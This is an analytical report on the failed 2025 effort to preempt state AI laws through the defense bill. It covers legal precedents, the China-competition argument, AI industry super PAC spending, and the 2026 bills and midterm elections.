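*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of how Congress handled earlier technologies, finds that Congress has often accepted arguments for uniformity but has usually supplied a federal rule at the same time. In the early 1960s California set the country's first limits on car emissions. Carmakers opposed national standards at first, but asked for them once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965 and overrode the states in 1967, while letting California seek a waiver. In the late 1980s food companies asked Congress to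 override state nutrition labeling rules. The first Bush administration was skeptical until legislators wrote tough federal rules and let states enforce them.

The closest case to what the AI industry wanted is the labeling of genetically modified food. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014, and within a month of its taking effect President Obama signed a bill that barred state labels and set a far weaker federal standard. But about half the states had similar proposals pending, and most experts thought the food posed no additional risk. There is no comparable agreement that advanced AI is safe. Supporters also like the precedent of airline deregulation in 1978, when Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes while cutting back its own economic rules. Federal safety regulation of airlines continued, however, and Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that under Supreme Court precedent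 Congress can't simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the feared chaos had not arrived, because only Colorado had passed a sweeping law. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, which is a national market with large economies of scale. That case has since become stronger. California and New York now have similar frontier laws, and CSIS reports that Illinois recently approved one that adds mandatory outside evaluation. Congress has tended to step in at about this stage, after several states have acted but before their rules are entrenched. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn supporters that a federal regulator can slow an industry more than the states did, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has.

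### Whether state laws help China

Perault made the China-competition argument in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed Washington. He wrote that if even a handful of states regulated models differently, development might slow and users would "simply get their AI products from other countries," possibly including China and Russia. Hedger wrote that a patchwork "hands a significant advantage to our global rivals." Josh Vlasto, co-founder of the super PAC Leading the Future, told TechCrunch that state laws would "slow us in the race against China."

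State laws plausibly slow developers a little. Labs have to write safety plans and file reports, and a mandatory audit could delay a release. But the laws that states have passed tend to match what the leading labs were already doing, according to CSIS, while bills that demanded much more have failed. State laws can also apply to Chinese companies. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A large Chinese developer selling there would in principle face the same duties, although New York would have trouble enforcing them against a company in Beijing.

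The argument also holds only if the delay is long enough to matter, and neither Perault nor Hedger estimated its length. Delaying a new model by six months might change the race, but two days hardly would. The European survey doesn't help much, because it covered startups' plans, not frontier labs' release dates. The clearest recent interruption to a leading American model came from the federal government. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS.

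Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones would not show whether state laws such as SB 53 slow American labs, because chips, talent, money and copying from rivals also affect the gap. Nobody can observe how far ahead American labs would be without SB 53. If the gap shrank after January 2026, the cause might be the law or better Chinese engineering.

Supporters of preemption are right that a delay does more harm when the US lead over China is small, because it would use up a larger share of that lead. They still have to show that state laws cause delays long enough to matter.

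### What winning means

Supporters also disagree about what the United States would lose. In the same filing in which he attacked the state patchwork, Hedger cited the race with China as a reason to oppose export controls. He criticized President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of AI chips and model weights. He also quoted David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who defined winning as the world consolidating "around the American tech stack." On this view, the United States wins by selling its technology to as many countries as possible.

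If beating China means winning market share, one can consistently favor selling it advanced chips and oppose regulation for the sake of beating it, because chip exports help and state laws might hurt. The two positions conflict if winning means keeping China's AI less capable than America's, because advanced chips would help Chinese labs much more than a safety report would slow American ones. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* therefore went too far in arguing that one can't hold both positions. Its criticism also applies more to Sacks, who pushed to loosen controls on sales to China, than to Hedger, who was objecting to a rule that restricted exports to much of the world.

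Only the second meaning would justify using a defense bill. A rival with better AI for hacking or weapons design could threaten the country directly, while losing customers abroad is mainly an economic problem, even if it eventually weakens the industry that the military relies on. But a concern about military capability would justify overriding only the state laws on advanced models, not Maryland's rules on how health insurers use AI to review claims or Utah's on therapy chatbots.

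Even for advanced models, security can justify more regulation as easily as less. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the federal government should take the lead on risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, because its agencies have expertise that states lack. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest labs to plan for those same risks. Overriding these laws without a federal replacement would have removed one of the few legal duties American labs have to guard against a biological attack.

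## How the groups lobbied, and why the provision was dropped

Supporters of preemption tried to persuade Congress through advertising, election spending and visits to the White House. Much of the money came through Leading the Future, a super PAC that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must disclose its donors and cannot give to candidates. Leading the Future funds two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Its nonprofit advocacy arm, Build American AI, runs issue ads. The founders modeled the network on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's group of super PACs, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker by the writer Molly White.

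### The announced $100 million

Leading the Future announced $100 million at its launch, Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026, it said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. Its filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) listed $50.3 million in contributions, according to NOTUS. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million, and everyone else had given about $300,000 in total. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and one of Joe Lonsdale's companies gave American Mission $250,000.

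The super PACs had disclosed about $51 million, or two-fifths of what the network said it had raised. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that they held $49.6 million in cash. The other $74 million may have gone to nonprofits, which need not name their donors, or the total may have included pledges. NOTUS also reported that Leading the Future had given $5 million to Build American AI, but the $39.3 million balance that Leading the Future reported is too high for that. It would have had about $40 million left after sending just the $5 million to each of the two super PACs.

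Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, which was all the money Leading the Future (2026) reported to the FEC for the first quarter. By April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's receipts for the election cycle at $75.1 million, so the super PAC's filings never reached the $100 million announced at its launch. The announced figures could still be right, because the nonprofit Build American AI alone had about $50 million in cash in August 2026, as Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported. Outsiders can't check the nonprofit's share, but nearly all the disclosed money came from four people with ties to two companies.

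### Advertisements and phone calls

Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising between its launch in late 2025 and the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. A nonprofit like this can run ads that name a candidate and criticize their record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit only has to tell the Internal Revenue Service once a year how much it raised in total, according to NOTUS.

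On November 24, the network announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. The campaign planned television, digital and social media advertisements, along with 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week, according to a memo cited in a CNBC report that Newsio reposted. That would be about 19 calls for each of the 535 members of Congress, which an office would probably notice but could easily ignore. No count of the calls actually made has surfaced. The campaign started late, eight days before House leaders gave up on including the provision in the defense bill.

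Companies also lobbied Congress directly. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal (2025). Federal law requires companies to report each quarter which issues and bills they lobbied on, but the reports don't divide spending by issue. A company that listed the NDAA could have spent the money lobbying on preemption or on military contracts. No filing that names the preemption provision has surfaced.

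### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. When the super PAC announced its opposition in November 2025, the governor had not yet signed his bill, and the preemption provision might have blocked it even if it became law. Attacking him also warned other state legislators that they could face similar opposition if they sponsored such a bill. Bores told CNBC that he too wanted a federal standard eventually, but objected to blocking state laws before Congress had written one.

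The network spent $8.2 million against Bores, more than a fifth of its election spending for the cycle, by Citation Needed's count. Three AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Most of that money came from Public First, a rival network that favors stronger AI rules. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First's nonprofit, which also does not have to disclose its donors, received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic in 2026.

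Bores came a close second in June. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the seat did not go to an opponent of AI regulation. One critic told Axios that the super PAC's failure to celebrate showed it knew it was not responsible (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026), though its silence is weak evidence of that. The attacks made Bores better known, and nobody can say how he would have done without either side's money.

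Adam Kovacevich, founder of the Chamber of Progress, thought Bores's supporters had wanted to say they elected a champion of AI regulation. He told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. Josh Vlasto, co-founder of Leading the Future, later denied to CNBC that the group opposed state laws and cited its support for the RAISE Act. The group had spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores, who sponsored the act, but Vlasto may have meant the softer version that New York finally adopted.

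Some candidates campaigned on the AI industry's opposition to them. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios reported that he spent months criticizing AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won in June, and planned to keep working on AI policy.

### From November 17 to December 2

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise made the plan public on November 17, 2025, when he told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were looking for a way to put a ban on state AI laws into the NDAA. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called it a "poison pill" the same day and promised to block it, according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Scalise led the effort with David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. They mainly wanted to stop regulation in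 New York and California, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

On Tuesday evening President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill." Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, posted a picture of himself at the White House that day and said he was there to discuss a national AI framework. The visit shows that the group had access, but not that Leamer persuaded Trump. Scalise had announced the plan a day earlier, and the administration had proposed in July to withhold broadband money from states with "burdensome" AI laws.

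Opponents organized quickly. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech" and federal overreach. On November 20, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts sent a letter urging fellow Democrats to commit to voting against the whole defense bill (Senator Markey's office, 2025). A supermajority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House Democrats, voted to oppose any preemption language in the bill. In total, 280 state lawmakers, 36 state attorneys general and more than 250 organizations opposed the provision. The numbers were similar in the summer, when 260 state lawmakers and 40 attorneys general opposed the moratorium, so Trump's endorsement had not changed many of their positions.

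A November 26 letter from Representative Matsui's office (2025) cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults, including 79% of Republicans and independents, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The finding suggests that most people oppose having no rules, but it does not show whether they prefer state or federal ones.

Scalise and Ted Cruz, who wrote the summer's Senate text, meanwhile showed lawmakers possible language, according to The Daily Signal. Bloomberg reported that some of the proposals would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. No draft was public, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the sponsors had offered to exempt state laws on children's safety, which might have won over some conservatives. Members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted the provision. On December 2 the Senate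 majority leader, John Thune, said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights", but that both sides were "kind of dug in".

Scalise conceded later that day, telling reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republican leaders were looking for another. The compromise bill that negotiators released a few days later did not include preemption.

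### Why it failed

Scalise blamed the choice of bill, saying in remarks quoted by PYMNTS that preemption was something "you have to build a separate coalition on". He had a point, since the defense committees had little reason to endanger a bill directing nearly $1 trillion in spending for a provision outside their field. The danger was real because Markey was asking Democrats to vote against the whole package. But a more suitable bill would probably not have been enough. Preemption had also failed in the budget bill five months earlier, and Congress did not pass it separately in the year that followed.

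The lack of a federal replacement explains more of why the provision was dropped. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that Cruz and Scalise had twice tried to override the states without a meaningful federal standard, which united child-safety groups and AI safety advocates with figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. Bores's position fits this account, because he objected to the order in which Congress would act, not to a national rule. Bloomberg's reporting complicates the account a little, because if some proposals did contain federal standards, the problem was that opponents found them too weak or never saw them.

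Some Republicans would have opposed preemption even with a strong federal standard. DeSantis, for example, wanted states to keep their authority over AI. This division mattered in the Senate, where Republicans needed seven Democratic votes even if they all voted together, and one more for each Republican who defected. It also weakened the tactic of attaching preemption to a must-pass bill, because Republican leaders could hardly accuse Democrats of holding up the defense bill over a provision that some Republicans also opposed.

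Another explanation is the haste that MacKenzie complained about. Scalise conceded only fifteen days after his announcement, and the secrecy probably lost the sponsors support, because lawmakers open to a narrow version could not tell whether this was one. But the summer's moratorium had a public text and seven weeks of debate, and the Senate still removed it by 99 to 1. More time would have helped only if the sponsors had used it to negotiate federal rules that some Democrats could accept.

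### The executive order and the bills of 2026

Trump then turned to an executive order, which can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. A draft that leaked in November would have created an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state laws in court. It would also have put broadband money at risk for states with "onerous" AI laws. The states expected to have $21 billion of that money left after paying for their networks, according to Broadband Breakfast, compared with the $500 million at stake in the summer. Trump signed an order on December 11, as Fortune (2025) reported, and it kept both methods. State laws remained in force unless a court struck them down or the state gave in, and legislatures kept passing new ones.

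After the order, supporters still needed Congress to act. In January 2026 Leamer and NetChoice signed the coalition letter asking for temporary preemption, and in March the White House sent its recommendations. The 269-page Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 4 was the first detailed bipartisan text. It included a three-year preemption and safety duties for the largest developers. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that writes voluntary AI standards, a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans sponsored it, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

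Democrats' willingness to sponsor preemption supports Transformer's explanation of the 2025 defeat. But a federal replacement did not end the opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called the plan the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted so many state laws.

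By June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium in 2025, was negotiating a different preemption package with the White House. In return for overriding some state laws, Congress would pass the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, age verification requirements, and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses. Her spokesperson told Axios that this was not "blanket pre-emption" (*Scoop*, 2026). The package would have answered the objections she had raised the year before, but it offered less to people whose main concern was catastrophic risk from advanced models.

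The next defense bill has attracted technology proposals too. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin filed amendments that would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material and would combat sexual deepfakes, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). No attempt to add AI preemption to the bill has surfaced, but the 2025 attempt became public only after both chambers had passed their bills.

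### The midterm elections

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the November 2026 general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED reporting that Stan cites. White, who tracks the spending, describes this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) as a way for a super PAC to pad its win rate by spreading modest sums among candidates who would win anyway. The spending may still buy goodwill, but it reveals little about whether the money can change a result.

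In the competitive race where the network spent the most, its super PACs put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The crypto industry supplied most of that money, so the figure is a poor measure of how the AI groups alone performed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

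Voters were not judging preemption in particular, since data centers were a much more visible issue. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Build American AI had itself turned to defending data centers in August, advertising in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

The change of majority matters more for preemption than the super PACs' record. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, but from January 2027 Republican leaders will no longer decide what goes into a must-pass bill. Congress had not preempted state AI laws as of early December 2026, and supporters of preemption will need Democratic leaders to agree before a bill can reach a vote in the next session.
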